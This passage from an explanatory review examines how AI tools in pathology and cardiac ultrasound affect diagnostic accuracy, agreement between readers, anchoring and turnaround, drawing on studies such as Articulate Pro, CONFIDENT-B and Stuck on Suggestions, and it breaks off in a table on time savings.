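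Some prostate tools are authorised in the US specifically as second readers. AccessGUDID's *Paige Prostate*, the official US device record, describes software that acts after the pathologist's initial review and marks the one spot most likely to contain cancer. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a competitor, Galen Second Read. Clarke (2025) reports that it is now called Ibex Prostate Detect and cites a company figure that unassisted pathologists missed 13% of the cancers the software identified. This figure excludes any cancers the software missed, which only the pathologist's own reading could find.

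The order in which the reader and the tool examine samples can greatly affect how many cancers the laboratory misses. Suppose that 1,000 samples contain cancer, and that a reader working alone would miss 50 of them and the tool alone would miss 40. If their misses are unrelated, both would miss only two of the same cancers (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04). In a second read, the laboratory would report the other 998 if the reader settled every disagreement correctly. In selective review, the reader would never see the 40 cancers that the tool missed. A concurrent read would fall between the two, depending on how thoroughly the reader searched slides the tool left unmarked.

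In practice the misses are related, because a tiny or damaged area of tumour is hard for both people and software to detect. That narrows the gap between 2 and 40, and there is no gap if the reader would also have missed everything the tool missed. With selective review, a person still signs off every patient if the tool picks out fields within each case, but if it picks out whole cases, the rest leave the laboratory without human review and are fully automated.

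Percentages are harder to check than the presence of cancer. In the earlier example, a Ki-67 tool reports 20.7% instead of 18% because it misses a larger share of the unstained nuclei than of the stained ones. In a review-and-accept workflow, a careful reader might spot the unmarked nuclei, but a hurried one would probably see a plausible number and sensible-looking marks. A second read would not reliably expose the error either, because the reader's own count could be off by almost as much by chance.

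Some software doesn't let the reader correct its measurements. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies* (Eloy and colleagues, 2023), pathologists could not adjust Paige Prostate's measurement of tumour length. The study gives this as the probable reason that measurements of cancers longer than 15 mm varied as much with the tool as without it.

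The one direct comparison here, from animal radiology, found no clear difference in reading time between a second read and seeing the software's answers from the start. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 types of finding in X-rays of 40 dogs. The eleven who saw the software's answers from the start averaged 189 seconds per image, and the eight who saw them only after recording their own averaged 191. Times varied so much from person to person that the study could easily have missed a real difference.

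The second readers revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that differed from the software's. They probably should have revised more, because the software was right more often than they were (94% against 90%). They were also less likely than the concurrent readers to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the software. The concurrent readers agreed with the software more often, whether it was right or wrong, which is a sign of anchoring on an answer they had already seen. A second read keeps the reader's opinion independent, but that achieves little if the reader then ignores the software. A hospital can address this by requiring someone to resolve each disagreement, as two English hospitals did.

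### Articulate Pro: the same tool in two arrangements

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes Articulate Pro, a study that introduced Paige Prostate into routine work at National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. The paper labels them sites A, B and C, in random order. Eleven specialists in urological pathology took part. The study collected 1,613 cases over about two years from June 2022, and 1,049 of them involved the tool.

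Paige Prostate labels each slide as suspicious or not and marks the most suspicious spot. It also proposes a Gleason score, with overlays that show where it found each growth pattern. Its developers trained it on slides from a New York cancer hospital, using the written pathology report as the label for each slide. Labelling slides this way saves pathologists from outlining tumours by hand, but any mistakes in the reports become mistakes in the training labels.

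The hospitals introduced the tool in phases:

| Phase | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No tool | 303 | 136 | 125 |
| 2. Second-read pilot | 25 | 13 | 10 |
| 3. Second read | 250 | 136 | 11 |
| 4. Concurrent read | 336 | 157 | 111 |

In phase 3, the pathologist first completed the case, including any extra stains and second opinions, and locked the report in the study's database. The tool's result appeared only after that. A disagreement required adjudication, through an extra stain or another pathologist's opinion, if the tool's finding would move the case between benign and suspicious or cancerous, or if the tool and the pathologist gave different Grade Groups. The study exempted differences between Group 4 and Group 5, which rarely affect immediate treatment. At each site, a board of pathologists and cancer doctors then judged whether any change to the report could have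 altered the patient's care.

### Second read: 21 changed reports

The pathologists changed 21 of 386 reports (5.4%) after seeing the tool's result, 12 at site A and 9 at site B. Nineteen changes were to the Grade Group, 12 upwards and 7 downwards. In the other two patients, one diagnosis changed from benign to Group 1 cancer and the other from benign to "atypical small acinar proliferation", a small area that looks suspicious but isn't conclusive.

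Five changes (1.3%) could have affected treatment:

- One patient moved from Group 3 to Group 2, which made active surveillance an option, though he chose hormones and radiotherapy.
- Another moved from Group 2 to Group 3, which ruled surveillance out, and had his prostate removed.
- A move from Group 3 to Group 4 made treatment more likely than watchful waiting.
- The patient with newly found Group 1 cancer went on to active surveillance.
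- The patient with the suspicious area would now have another biopsy more readily if his blood test rose.

With only five such patients, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 3%. Browning and colleagues estimate that the tool could improve the reports on 3,000 to 5,000 of the UK's 70,000 to 100,000 prostate biopsies a year. By the same arithmetic, only about 900 to 1,300 patients a year would have different treatment options. The figures might be higher in ordinary hospitals, where general pathologists report most biopsies.

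The rules sent 142 cases (37%) to adjudication, and the pathologists chose to adjudicate another 16. That is roughly seven or eight adjudications for each changed report, and more than 30 for each change that might have mattered to treatment. Much of the adjudication came from differences in grading. The tool and the pathologist gave the same Grade Group for 117 of 183 cancers at site A (kappa 0.51) and 50 of 98 at site B (kappa 0.38). At each site, their grades differed by more than one group for 13 cancers.

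Site C reported 11 cases in phase 3 before the study team cut the phase short because the adjudication and detailed data entry took too long. This suggests that a busy department will struggle with a rule that sends more than a third of cases for further work. It doesn't show that second reading is impractical in general, because the data entry was for research and would not be needed in routine use.

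The pathologists often settled on a different grade from the tool's. In the paper's list of changed cases, the final Grade Group matched the tool's in only 9 of the 19 grade changes. In two cases the pathologist had chosen Group 3, the tool proposed Group 4, and the final grade was Group 2. The tool seems to have helped mainly by prompting another look. But these pathologists' kappa of 0.63 with one another suggests that another look would have changed some grades even without the tool. The study had no comparison group in which colleagues re-examined cases without the tool, so its results can't separate the value of the software from that of a second opinion.

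The second read also protected patients from the tool's misses. At site B, the tool marked nothing suspicious in two cases diagnosed as cancer in the final reports, so the pathologists had to find those cancers without its help.

### A decision put off until the tool had spoken

In the patient whose report changed from benign to Group 1 cancer, the pathologist had seen the tiny area before opening the tool's result, although the change makes it look as if they had missed it. They thought the area was probably benign and were considering immunohistochemistry to make sure. But they knew the tool's result was coming and expected it to mark the area as suspicious, which would support the request for the stain. So they recorded the case as benign, opened the tool's result, found the area marked as expected, and ordered the stain, which led to the diagnosis of cancer.

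Browning and colleagues believe the pathologist would have ordered the stain even without the tool, so one of the five changes that might have affected treatment was probably not the tool's doing. The case also shows a weakness in second reading as a research method. The first result is supposed to represent what the reader would have done alone, but a reader who expects help may not make a full effort.

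Expecting the tool can also have the opposite effect. At site A, pathologists called 9.2% of cases suspicious but inconclusive in the second-read phase, compared with 6.0% before the tool arrived and 3.9% in the concurrent phase. The difference may be due to chance, but Browning and colleagues also suggest that pathologists may have looked harder, or overthought their cases, so that the tool would not reveal something they had missed.

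### Concurrent read: fewer stains, mixed effects on turnaround

In phase 4, the pathologists could consult the tool whenever they liked, and nobody had to adjudicate disagreements. The study compared this phase with phase 1, adjusting for the mix of diagnoses. It measured turnaround time from the laboratory's receipt of the sample to the signed report.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
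| Cases with immunohistochemistry, no tool | 38.9% | 25.7% | 40.0% |
| Cases with immunohistochemistry, concurrent read | 24.1% | 14.0% | 20.7% |
| Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.50 (0.35 to 0.71) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.82) | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.62) |
| Mean turnaround, no tool | 163.4 hours | 134.4 hours | 302.7 hours |
| Mean turnaround, concurrent read | 130.6 hours | 140.1 hours | 274.3 hours |
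| Adjusted change in hours (95% confidence interval) | −30.1 (−40.7 to −19.5) | +6.4 (−7.8 to +20.6) | −28.9 (−61.1 to +3.4) |

An odds ratio compares the odds of needing a stain (cases with one divided by cases without) in the two phases. At site A the odds halved, from 118/185 to 81/255. The share of cases with a stain fell less, by a little over a third, from 38.9% to 24.1%.

The fall in staining is the study's most convincing result. It was large and statistically significant at all three hospitals. Because the hospitals started the study at different times, a coincidental change in practice is a less likely explanation. Eloy and colleagues had also found a fall of about 20% with the same software. Yet of the eight pathologists who answered the final survey, only one agreed that the tool might reduce requests for stains, and six were neutral.

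The effect on turnaround time is less clear. Only site A's reduction was statistically significant. All four pathologists at site A became faster, and the time between a pathologist receiving a case and signing it fell by an adjusted 24.7 hours, so most of the gain came after the slides had left the laboratory bench. Site A had also built the tool into its laboratory computer system. Site C's reduction was almost as large but was based on fewer cases, and only two of its four phase 4 pathologists had taken part in phase 1. At site B, a second pathologist reviews every case before the weekly or other scheduled team meeting, and Browning and colleagues think the timing of this meeting determines turnaround there, regardless of the tool.

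Avoided stains probably account for only part of site A's 30 hours. *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies* (Chatrian and colleagues, 2021) includes an audit in which cases took an average of 7 days 10 hours with immunohistochemistry and 4 days 5 hours without it, a difference of 77 hours. At site A, about 15 fewer cases in every 100 needed a stain. If each avoided stain saved 77 hours, the overall average would fall by about 11 hours. Even that is probably too high, because stained cases are harder and would take longer anyway. The rest must come from other causes, such as quicker decisions, growing experience or a smaller backlog.

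### How far the results can be trusted

Articulate Pro compared earlier patients with later ones, so anything else that changed in the meantime could look like an effect of the tool. Browning and colleagues report no major changes in laboratory processes, and the adjustment for diagnosis helps. But neither rules out changes in workload, or pathologists ordering fewer stains because they knew their orders were being counted.

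A larger problem is that the study had no independent reference standard. The tool was assessed against the final signed report, which a pathologist wrote after seeing the tool's result. If both the tool and the pathologist missed a cancer in phase 4, the case counts as a correct benign diagnosis. The mix of diagnoses and grades did not differ significantly between phases 1 and 4, which is some evidence against a large shift in practice, but a few missed cancers among 604 cases would hardly change the mix.

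In the second-read phase, pathologists ultimately reported cancer or a suspicious area in 11 of the 54 cases in which the tool marked nothing. In the concurrent phase, they did so in only 6 of 120 such cases, although the software was the same. Perhaps the later cases were easier, or the second-read phase had made pathologists unusually cautious. Or perhaps pathologists became less willing to call an area suspicious if the tool had not marked it. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, but the last would be worrying, because the surveyed pathologists ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the tool's most useful function.

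All the readers were specialists, and the eight who answered the survey were mostly very experienced and probably keener on AI than average. General pathologists might gain more from the tool because they make more errors, but they might also be less able to recognise its mistakes.

Paige supplied the software and also took part in the study. Browning and colleagues disclose that the company was the industrial partner in the funding application. One author, then a Paige employee, contributed to the design, text, figures and tables, and another employee helped draft the paper. The British government funded the study, and Paige did not carry out the statistical analysis. This arrangement is common and doesn't invalidate the results, but the vendor helped choose what to measure.

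The ISRCTN trial registry classes the project as a service evaluation, not as research or a clinical trial. In the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), lead author Clare Verrill calls the study vital evidence that the NHS can introduce the technology safely and effectively alongside expert pathologists. The study supports the claim that specialists can work with the tool and order fewer stains. Its evidence for safety is weaker, because nobody independently checked the concurrent diagnoses or followed the patients to see whether cancers had been missed.

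### CONFIDENT-B: a check on what the reader missed

An older trial from the Netherlands had a better way to detect missed cancers. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) describes CONFIDENT-B, which ran in Utrecht from September 2022 to May 2023. Pathologists examined sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes to which a breast cancer is likely to spread. The work is tedious because about two thirds of specimens contain no cancer. In the assisted group, a Visiopharm tool outlined suspicious cells in red, orange or yellow, from most to least likely to be cancer, and the pathologist read the slides with these outlines visible.

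Whenever a pathologist found no cancer on the routine slides, with or without the tool, the laboratory rechecked the case with immunohistochemistry. The trial could therefore count the cancers that readers had overlooked, which Articulate Pro could not do in its concurrent phase. On the routine slides, assisted pathologists found 15 of 25 metastases (60%) and unassisted pathologists found 19 of 34 (56%). For micrometastases, which are smaller than 2 mm and usually affect treatment, the figures were 8 of 10 and 7 of 14. Both differences favour the tool, but the numbers are too small to establish that it helped.

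The trial's main measure was how often pathologists needed immunohistochemistry to find a metastasis. They needed it for 10 of 25 metastases with the tool and 15 of 34 without, a relative risk of 0.91 that could easily be chance. After adjustment for the size of the metastases, the relative risk was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.88). The laboratory switched the tool on and off every two weeks instead of assigning each specimen at random, and the assisted group happened to contain more tiny clusters of tumour cells. These nearly always need immunohistochemistry, which is why the adjustment matters so much. The estimated saving was about €3,000, before the cost of the software.

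The assisted pathologists missed two micrometastases. One was in tissue damaged by heat during surgery, and the tool missed it too. The tool had outlined part of the other in yellow and orange, but the pathologist overlooked it, probably because they had not checked those marks. Each slide had about ten marks, seven of them yellow, and each specimen had about nine slides, so a reader who checked every mark had to review more than 90 per specimen, nearly all false alarms. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues conclude that readers must review even the low-suspicion marks, and want a display that collects them in a gallery for faster checking.

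Looking only at the marks would turn a concurrent read into selective review, although it would be quick, as the Utrecht team points out. On its own, the tool marked all 17 large metastases and 23 of the 24 micrometastases, but only 8 of the 18 tiny clusters. Those clusters usually don't affect treatment, except in patients who have had drug treatment before surgery, who made up about 42% of the participants.

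Assisted pathologists spent an average of 3 minutes 41 seconds on the routine slides of a specimen, compared with 6 minutes 4 seconds without the tool, even though the timed specimens in the assisted group had more slides. But a researcher sitting beside the pathologist with a stopwatch timed only 27 specimens, and one pathologist read 23 of them. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues also urge caution about the saving because the pathologists knew that a stain would follow every negative reading. Without that stain, they might have searched the routine slides more carefully and taken longer.

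## Why assisted readers agree more, and whether they are more often right

Readers who can see a measurement tool's result usually agree more closely than readers who can't. The tool may have corrected their mistakes, or it may only have drawn them towards the same number. Measuring agreement alone can't show which happened, because readers who give weight to a shared number move closer together even when that number is wrong.

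### Three studies with large gains in agreement

In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation*, Solass, Desteffani and colleagues (2026) asked two breast pathologists and three medical students in Bern to score 50 breast cancers by eye and then, four weeks later, with a tool from Indica Labs. The students' only pathology training was a two-hour session on scoring. The tool outlines the tumour, colours each nucleus as stained or unstained and calculates the Ki-67 index, but the reader decides the final score.

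Two older studies used many more readers and fewer samples. For *AI improves accuracy, agreement and efficiency of pathologists for Ki67 assessments*, a Toronto team recruited 90 self-identified pathologists online. Each assessed ten small discs of breast cancer tissue twice, once with a tool and once without, in random order. Every disc had a true Ki-67 index between 7% and 28%, a range in which readers find it hard to agree. *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction* (Frei, Oberson and colleagues, 2023) tested 69 participants in an online seminar for Swiss pathologists. They estimated the tumour cell percentage in ten small regions of bowel cancer, first without the tool and then with its percentage on the screen and a coloured dot on each cell.

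| Study and readers | Measurement | ICC, no tool | ICC, with tool | Kappa, no tool | Kappa, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solass and colleagues, 3 students | Ki-67, 50 tumours | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Solass and colleagues, 2 pathologists | Ki-67, 50 tumours | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| The Toronto study, 90 readers | Ki-67, 10 discs | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Frei and colleagues, 69 readers | Tumour cells, 10 regions | 0.80 | 0.93 | – | – |

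The kappas measure agreement on whether the index reached a cut-off, which was 15% in Bern and 20% in Toronto. With the tool, the Bern students agreed with one another far more than the pathologists did without it.

But Solass and colleagues had no independent reference standard, so their results don't show whether anyone became more accurate. They could compare results only with the original hospital reports, each signed by two pathologists. The tool put 11 of the 50 tumours (22%) in a different Ki-67 category from the report, and nobody investigated which was right. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports near-perfect agreement between assisted readers, yet all five matched the tool's Ki-67 category in only 23 tumours. Every reader worked without the tool first, so practice may explain part of the gain in agreement, especially for the students. Solass and colleagues,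 some of whom work for Indica Labs, accept that they can't rule out that readers anchored on the tool's number.

Their results for another protein, the progesterone receptor, show that a gain in agreement can be ambiguous. The pathologists' kappa rose from 0.33 to 0.89 and the students' from 0.17 to 0.81. The coefficients of the study's statistical model suggest that the pathologists' scores for this protein rose when they saw the tool's results, while the students' scores stayed about the same on average. The pathologists therefore seem to have moved towards the students, although Solass and colleagues describe the tool as having more influence on the students. The pathologists' new scores may have been more accurate, if the tool picked up faint staining that they had missed, but the study can't show whether they were.

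The other two studies compared readers' estimates with hand counts. In Toronto, the readers' average error fell from 5.9 percentage points to 2.1. This excludes 26 of the 116 people who finished, each of whom had made at least one error of more than 20 points, but the researchers report similar trends with everyone included. Only about 14% of the participants were practising pathologists. In the Swiss seminar, the typical distance from the hand count fell from 9.9 points to 5.8. Participants changed 477 of their 690 estimates, and 341 of those changes (71%) brought the estimate closer to the hand count. The seminar had no break between the two rounds and no group that tried again without the tool, so a second look may also have helped.

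Readers can also reach close agreement without software. Li, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted interpretation of Ki-67 expression and repeatability in breast cancer*, gave pathologists a printed reference card for Ki-67 indices from 5% to 90%. Three pathologists then scored 150 tumours with the card and with an AI tool, and agreed very well with each other using either method.

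### Why readers also converge on a wrong number

Suppose that a reader's final answer is a weighted average of their own estimate and the tool's:

F = (1 − w) × I + w × A

Here F is the final answer, I is the reader's independent estimate, A is the tool's result and w is the weight that the reader gives it. A reader with a w of 0 ignores the tool, and one with a w of 1 copies it. Now take two readers with the same w. Both answers contain the same amount of A, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

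F₁ − F₂ = (1 − w) × (I₁ − I₂)

If w is 0.44, two readers who were ten points apart end up 5.6 points apart. The standard deviation of a whole group shrinks by the same factor. This factor does not depend on the tool's result, A, so the readers move closer together by the same amount whether the tool is right or wrong. The result affects only where they end up, because their average moves a fraction w of the way towards A.

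Suppose 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and a genetic test needs at least 25%. Readers working alone average 20%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and their estimates follow a bell curve. The tool wrongly gives 32%. With a w of 0.44, the readers' average becomes 0.56 × 20 + 0.44 × 32 = 25.3%, and their standard deviation falls to 0.56 × 8 = 4.5 points. The share of readers who wrongly accept the sample for testing rises from 27% to 52%.

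The table also includes a tool that gives the correct answer and one that is even further from it. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| | No tool | Tool gives 20% (correct) | Tool gives 32% | Tool gives 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' average | 20.0% | 20.0% | 25.3% | 31.0% |
| Standard deviation, in points | 8.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Readers on the wrong side of 25% | 27% | 13% | 52% | 91% |
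| Chance that two readers choose the same side | 61% | 77% | 50% | 84% |
| Typical error, in points | 8.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 11.9 |

The standard deviation is the same in all three columns with a tool, so it can't show which tool is correct. Agreement on the category is highest with the worst tool, because that tool moves nearly every reader's estimate well past the cut-off. Agreement is lower when the tool gives 32%, because the readers' average is then almost exactly at the cut-off, with half of them on each side.

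The typical error also behaves unexpectedly. It falls from 8.0 to 6.9 points when the tool gives 32%, even though almost twice as many readers reach the wrong decision. An identity discussed in *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* explains this:

average squared error = (readers' average − truth)² + (standard deviation)²

Without the tool, the squared shared error plus the squared scatter is 0² + 8², or 64. With the tool, it is 5.3² + 4.5², or about 48. The total falls because the tool reduces the squared scatter by more than it adds in squared shared error. For these readers, a tool could be wrong by about 15 points before it made their typical error worse. A study that reports only the average error could therefore record an improvement while more patients fall on the wrong side of a cut-off.

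The same thing happens when people influence one another. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes groups whose members learn each other's estimates and cluster around a common value, which can be far from the truth.

### How well the formula fits real readers

The calculation assumes that every reader gives the tool the same weight. If half of them ignored a tool that gave 45% and the other half copied it, the standard deviation of their estimates would rise from 8 points to about 14. Readers who differ in how much they trust a tool can therefore disagree with each other more when they use it, particularly when its estimate is far from their own.

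The figures that Frei and colleagues published for each region allow a rough check of the formula. How far the readers' average moved towards the tool's figure gives an estimate of w, which the formula uses to predict the new standard deviation.

| Region | Hand count | Tool | Readers alone, mean (SD) | Readers with tool, mean (SD) | Predicted SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 62% | 55.0% (13.1) | 58.9% (6.0) | 5.8 |
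| 2 | 49% | 39% | 41.3% (10.3) | 40.2% (5.1) | 5.4 |
| 3 | 57% | 54% | 49.0% (11.5) | 49.1% (5.4) | 11.3 |
| 9 | 73% | 65% | 75.8% (10.2) | 69.1% (6.1) | 3.9 |

The prediction is good for regions 1 and 2. In region 9 the readers stayed further apart than the formula predicts, probably because some followed the tool and others resisted it. In region 3 the standard deviation halved although the average hardly moved, which a single weight can't explain. Perhaps the readers with extreme estimates reconsidered them and the others kept theirs.

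In regions 2 and 9, readers agreed more but their average became less accurate. In region 9, the tool missed part of the tumour and detected too many cells in the surrounding tissue. The readers' average moved from 2.8 points on one side of the hand count to 3.9 points on the other. Individual readers still became more accurate on the whole, because the scatter between them fell by much more than their shared error grew.

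On one of the Toronto discs, readers differed widely in how much weight they gave the tool. The hand count was 27.8% and the tool gave 33.9%. The readers' average rose from 19.6% without the tool to 32.3% with it, almost 90% of the way to the tool's figure. If every reader had given the tool that weight, the standard deviation would have dropped from 4.1 points to about 0.5, but it was still 3.8. Most readers must have roughly copied the tool's figure while a minority gave it much less weight. The readers' average with the tool was above the hand count, but their average error still fell from 8.5 points to 5.6 because without the tool they had been so far below it.

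### A test with an unreliable tool

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied how strongly a tool influences its readers, including when it is wrong. They recruited 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one other member of a pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Each person estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 images of breast and bowel cancer, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with a tool's estimate on the screen. In each round, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image for half of the images.

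The researchers used a working tool, so its mistakes were realistic. They had trained it on one public collection of breast cancer images and applied it to images from three collections. Its percentage was highly accurate for about half of the images and substantially too high or too low for the rest. Readers saw this percentage, the cells the tool had detected and some example images meant to explain how it reached its result.

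The readers became more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

The researchers then fitted a version of the weighted-average formula to all 560 pairs of estimates. The reader's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the tool's estimate had 0.44. These weights were 0.57 and 0.41 without the countdown and 0.50 and 0.48 with it, so readers seemed to rely on the tool more when hurried.

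In 67 cases, readers moved their estimate across the 25% cut-off that some genetic tests require, to agree with the tool. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and created one in 38. The excess of harmful changes could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit at this cut-off to match the fall in average error. As in the worked example, estimates can get closer to the truth on average and still end up on the wrong side of a cut-off.

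Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful changes by all 560 readings and report a rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that earlier studies found in other medical fields. Because the 560 include all readings in which the tool was right or the reader was already wrong, the chance that a reader abandons a correct answer when the tool contradicts it must be higher than 7%. Harmful changes were no more common under time pressure, with 19 in each condition, but the mean error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

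A weight of 0.44 can be reasonable. If a reader and a tool are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the best policy is to give each a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues point out that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice, which is often too little. Problems arise when readers can't give a bad result less weight. These readers partly managed to, giving the tool's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own and 0.30 when it was further away. In the worked example, a weight of 0.30 would put 40% of readers on the wrong side of the cut-off, down from 52% but still more than the 27% who would be wrong with no tool.

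However, the weights probably overstate the tool's influence. Readers who estimate the same image twice give somewhat different answers, and both the second answer and the tool's result tend towards the truth. The two would therefore resemble each other to some extent even if the reader never saw the tool's result. The higher weight under the countdown may also be overstated, because a rushed first estimate is a poorer guide to the reader's next answer. Some of the 67 changes at the cut-off would also have happened without the tool, but the study had no group that repeated the task without it, so their number is unknown.

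Experience seemed to protect readers somewhat against relying too much on the tool. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the tool) to 1 (adopting its answer), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. Only two people were in the lowest band, so the comparison with beginners is weak. However, an experienced reader who discounts the tool will also discount it when it is right.

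### Differences in the image and differences in the reading

All of these readers looked at the same images. In heart ultrasound, the operator also makes the image, and two operators can disagree because they recorded different views of the heart. A common fault is foreshortening, in which the ultrasound plane misses the tip of the main pumping chamber and makes the chamber look too short.

In *Real-time deep learning-based image guiding and automated left ventricular measurements*, Pettersen, Sabo and colleagues (2025) tested software for both sources of disagreement in 47 patients in Trondheim, Norway. Two sonographers and a cardiologist scanned each patient, one straight after the other. One sonographer, chosen at random, had a guidance tool that measured the chamber's length during the scan and warned if a view looked foreshortened. Afterwards, the operators traced their own recordings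 by hand, and a separate tool measured all the recordings automatically.

The table shows the coefficient of variation between the sonographer's result and the cardiologist's, averaged over patients. Lower figures mean closer agreement.

| Measurement | Hand tracing, no guidance | Automatic, no guidance | Automatic, sonographer guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume when full | 15% | 8% | 6% |
| Volume after contraction | 19% | 11% | 10% |
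| Strain (how far the heart muscle shortens) | 11% | 6% | 7% |
| Ejection fraction | 9% | 9% | 8% |

Guidance and automatic measurement together reduced variation in both volumes and in strain, but not significantly in ejection fraction. Nearly all of the gain came from the automatic measurement. Live guidance cut the average foreshortening from 2.1 mm to 0.5 mm, but for these experienced operators this made little difference to the measurements. *Real-time guiding by deep learning during echocardiography to reduce left ventricular foreshortening* (Sabo, Pettersen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report from the same project, also found that guidance combined with hand tracing did not improve agreement. The ICC for the full volume was 0.87, compared with 0.92 without guidance.

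The middle column separates the two sources of variation. One program traced both recordings by the same rule, so the remaining 8% for the full volume comes mainly from differences between the recordings, including any real change in the patient between scans. Variation adds up in squares, and 8² is a little over a quarter of 15², so hand tracing accounted for very roughly 70% of the disagreement and the recording for the rest. A tool that only measures finished recordings can't remove the recording's share.

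Measurements of ejection fraction probably failed to improve because ejection fraction is a ratio. Suppose the true volumes are 120 ml when full and 60 ml after contraction, which gives an ejection fraction of 50%. A reader who traces both outlines too generously might get 138 ml and 69 ml. Each volume is 15% too high, but the ejection fraction is still 50%. Automatic tracing removes that kind of error, which corrects the volumes but leaves the ejection fraction unchanged. An error in only one outline does change the ejection fraction. For example, volumes of 120 ml and 69 ml give 42.5%. With 47 patients, the study could also have missed a small improvement.

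The automatic ejection fractions were also 2 to 6 points lower than the hand-traced ones, depending on the operator. A patient measured at 38% by hand might measure 32% to 36% by software, a range that includes the 35% cut-off for resynchronisation therapy. Pettersen and colleagues had no independent measurement, such as magnetic resonance imaging, to show which method was more accurate. Two operators using the software would agree about such a patient as well as they did before, but the treatment they recommend might change.

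### Telling improvement from shared error

The most useful extra figure is the average difference between the readers and an independent reference standard, with its plus or minus sign kept. In Toronto, readers averaged 2.7 points below the hand count when working alone and 0.7 points above it with the tool. As far as the hand count can be trusted, the tool improved their readings by largely correcting the group's undercounting.

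When the signs of the errors are kept, Frei and colleagues' results by region show that the readers' average fell further below the hand count with the tool. The overall difference was −2.8 points without the tool, with the average below the hand count in six regions and above it in four, and −4.1 points with the tool, with the average below in all ten. The tool never exceeded the hand count, probably because it tended to split long, thin cells in the surrounding tissue and count each of them more than once. The readers seem to have adopted its underestimate. Individually they were closer to the truth, because their scatter fell so much, but they now shared an error that they had not had in the same form before.

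A laboratory with a fixed cut-off also needs to know how many readings fall on the wrong side of it, because readers can agree closely while most of them are wrong. For one Toronto disc, the hand count was 19.8% and the cut-off was 20%. Without the tool, 89% of readers put the index at 20% or more, whereas 87% put it below 20% when they used the tool. Agreement was almost the same, but the majority went from wrong to right. A slightly higher hand count would have reversed that verdict, so the readers' average, which fell from 28.6% to 18.0% with the tool, is better evidence. On two other discs, most unaided readers also chose the wrong side, by estimating too low, and nearly all were right with the tool.

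In both studies, the tool alone was more accurate on average than the assisted readers. Calculated from the published figures for each disc, the Toronto tool's average error was 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 for the assisted readers. Frei and colleagues conclude that assisted pathologists were more accurate than either the pathologists or the tool alone, but their averages don't support the comparison with the tool, which was 4.1 points from the hand count while the assisted readers were 5.8. The assisted readers did better than the tool in the four regions where its error was largest. Most of the gain in these two studies therefore came from readers moving towards a good tool, and their own judgement helped mainly where the tool was poor.

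Readers' confidence is a poor substitute for any of these measurements. Participants in the Swiss seminar felt more confident with the tool in 80% of their assessments. Rosbach and colleagues found that confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, and that people who felt more confident while using the tool also relied on it more. Readers do not always recognise the tool's influence. The Swiss participants rated it as unhelpful in 32 assessments, but changed their answer in 23 of them.

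Shared error also makes a second opinion less useful. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* gives the standard conditions for improving estimates by combining them: people's errors are not positively correlated, and their estimates are right on average. Two pathologists who have seen the same wrong number may meet neither condition. If the tool in the worked example gave 45%, two assisted readers would choose the same side of the cut-off 84% of the time, and 99% of those agreements would be wrong.

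## How much operator time is saved, and where it comes from

A tool that leaves accuracy unchanged may still be worth having if it saves enough skilled time. Published savings range from 9% to 92%, partly because researchers measure different things. Reading time is the minutes a person spends on a case, whereas turnaround time also includes the waiting before the report is signed. Daily throughput is the number of cases one person finishes in a working day. Staff cost is what the laboratory pays for everyone's time on a case.

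These measures can change independently. If a pathologist reads a biopsy two minutes faster but the slide has already waited three days for a stain, the patient hardly gets the report any sooner. In Articulate Pro, turnaround at one hospital fell by about 30 hours, far longer than a pathologist spends reading a prostate biopsy, so faster reading alone cannot explain the drop. Staff cost falls only if the laboratory pays for fewer hours or uses the freed hours for other useful work, and the price of the tool reduces any saving.

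### A simple model of assisted reading

When a reader reviews a tool's measurement and then accepts or corrects it, the average time per case is roughly:

assisted time = waiting + checking + (share needing correction × correction time)

Suppose a measurement takes 120 seconds by hand. With the tool, the reader waits 10 seconds for the result, then takes 40 seconds to check it and another 100 seconds to correct it if needed. If 20% of the results need correction, the average is 10 + 40 + (0.2 × 100) = 70 seconds, a saving of 50 seconds per measurement. If 60% need correction, the average is 110 seconds and the saving falls to 10 seconds.

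| | Waiting | Checking | Correcting, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | – | – | – | 120 s |
| 20% need correction | 10 s | 40 s | 20 s | 70 s |
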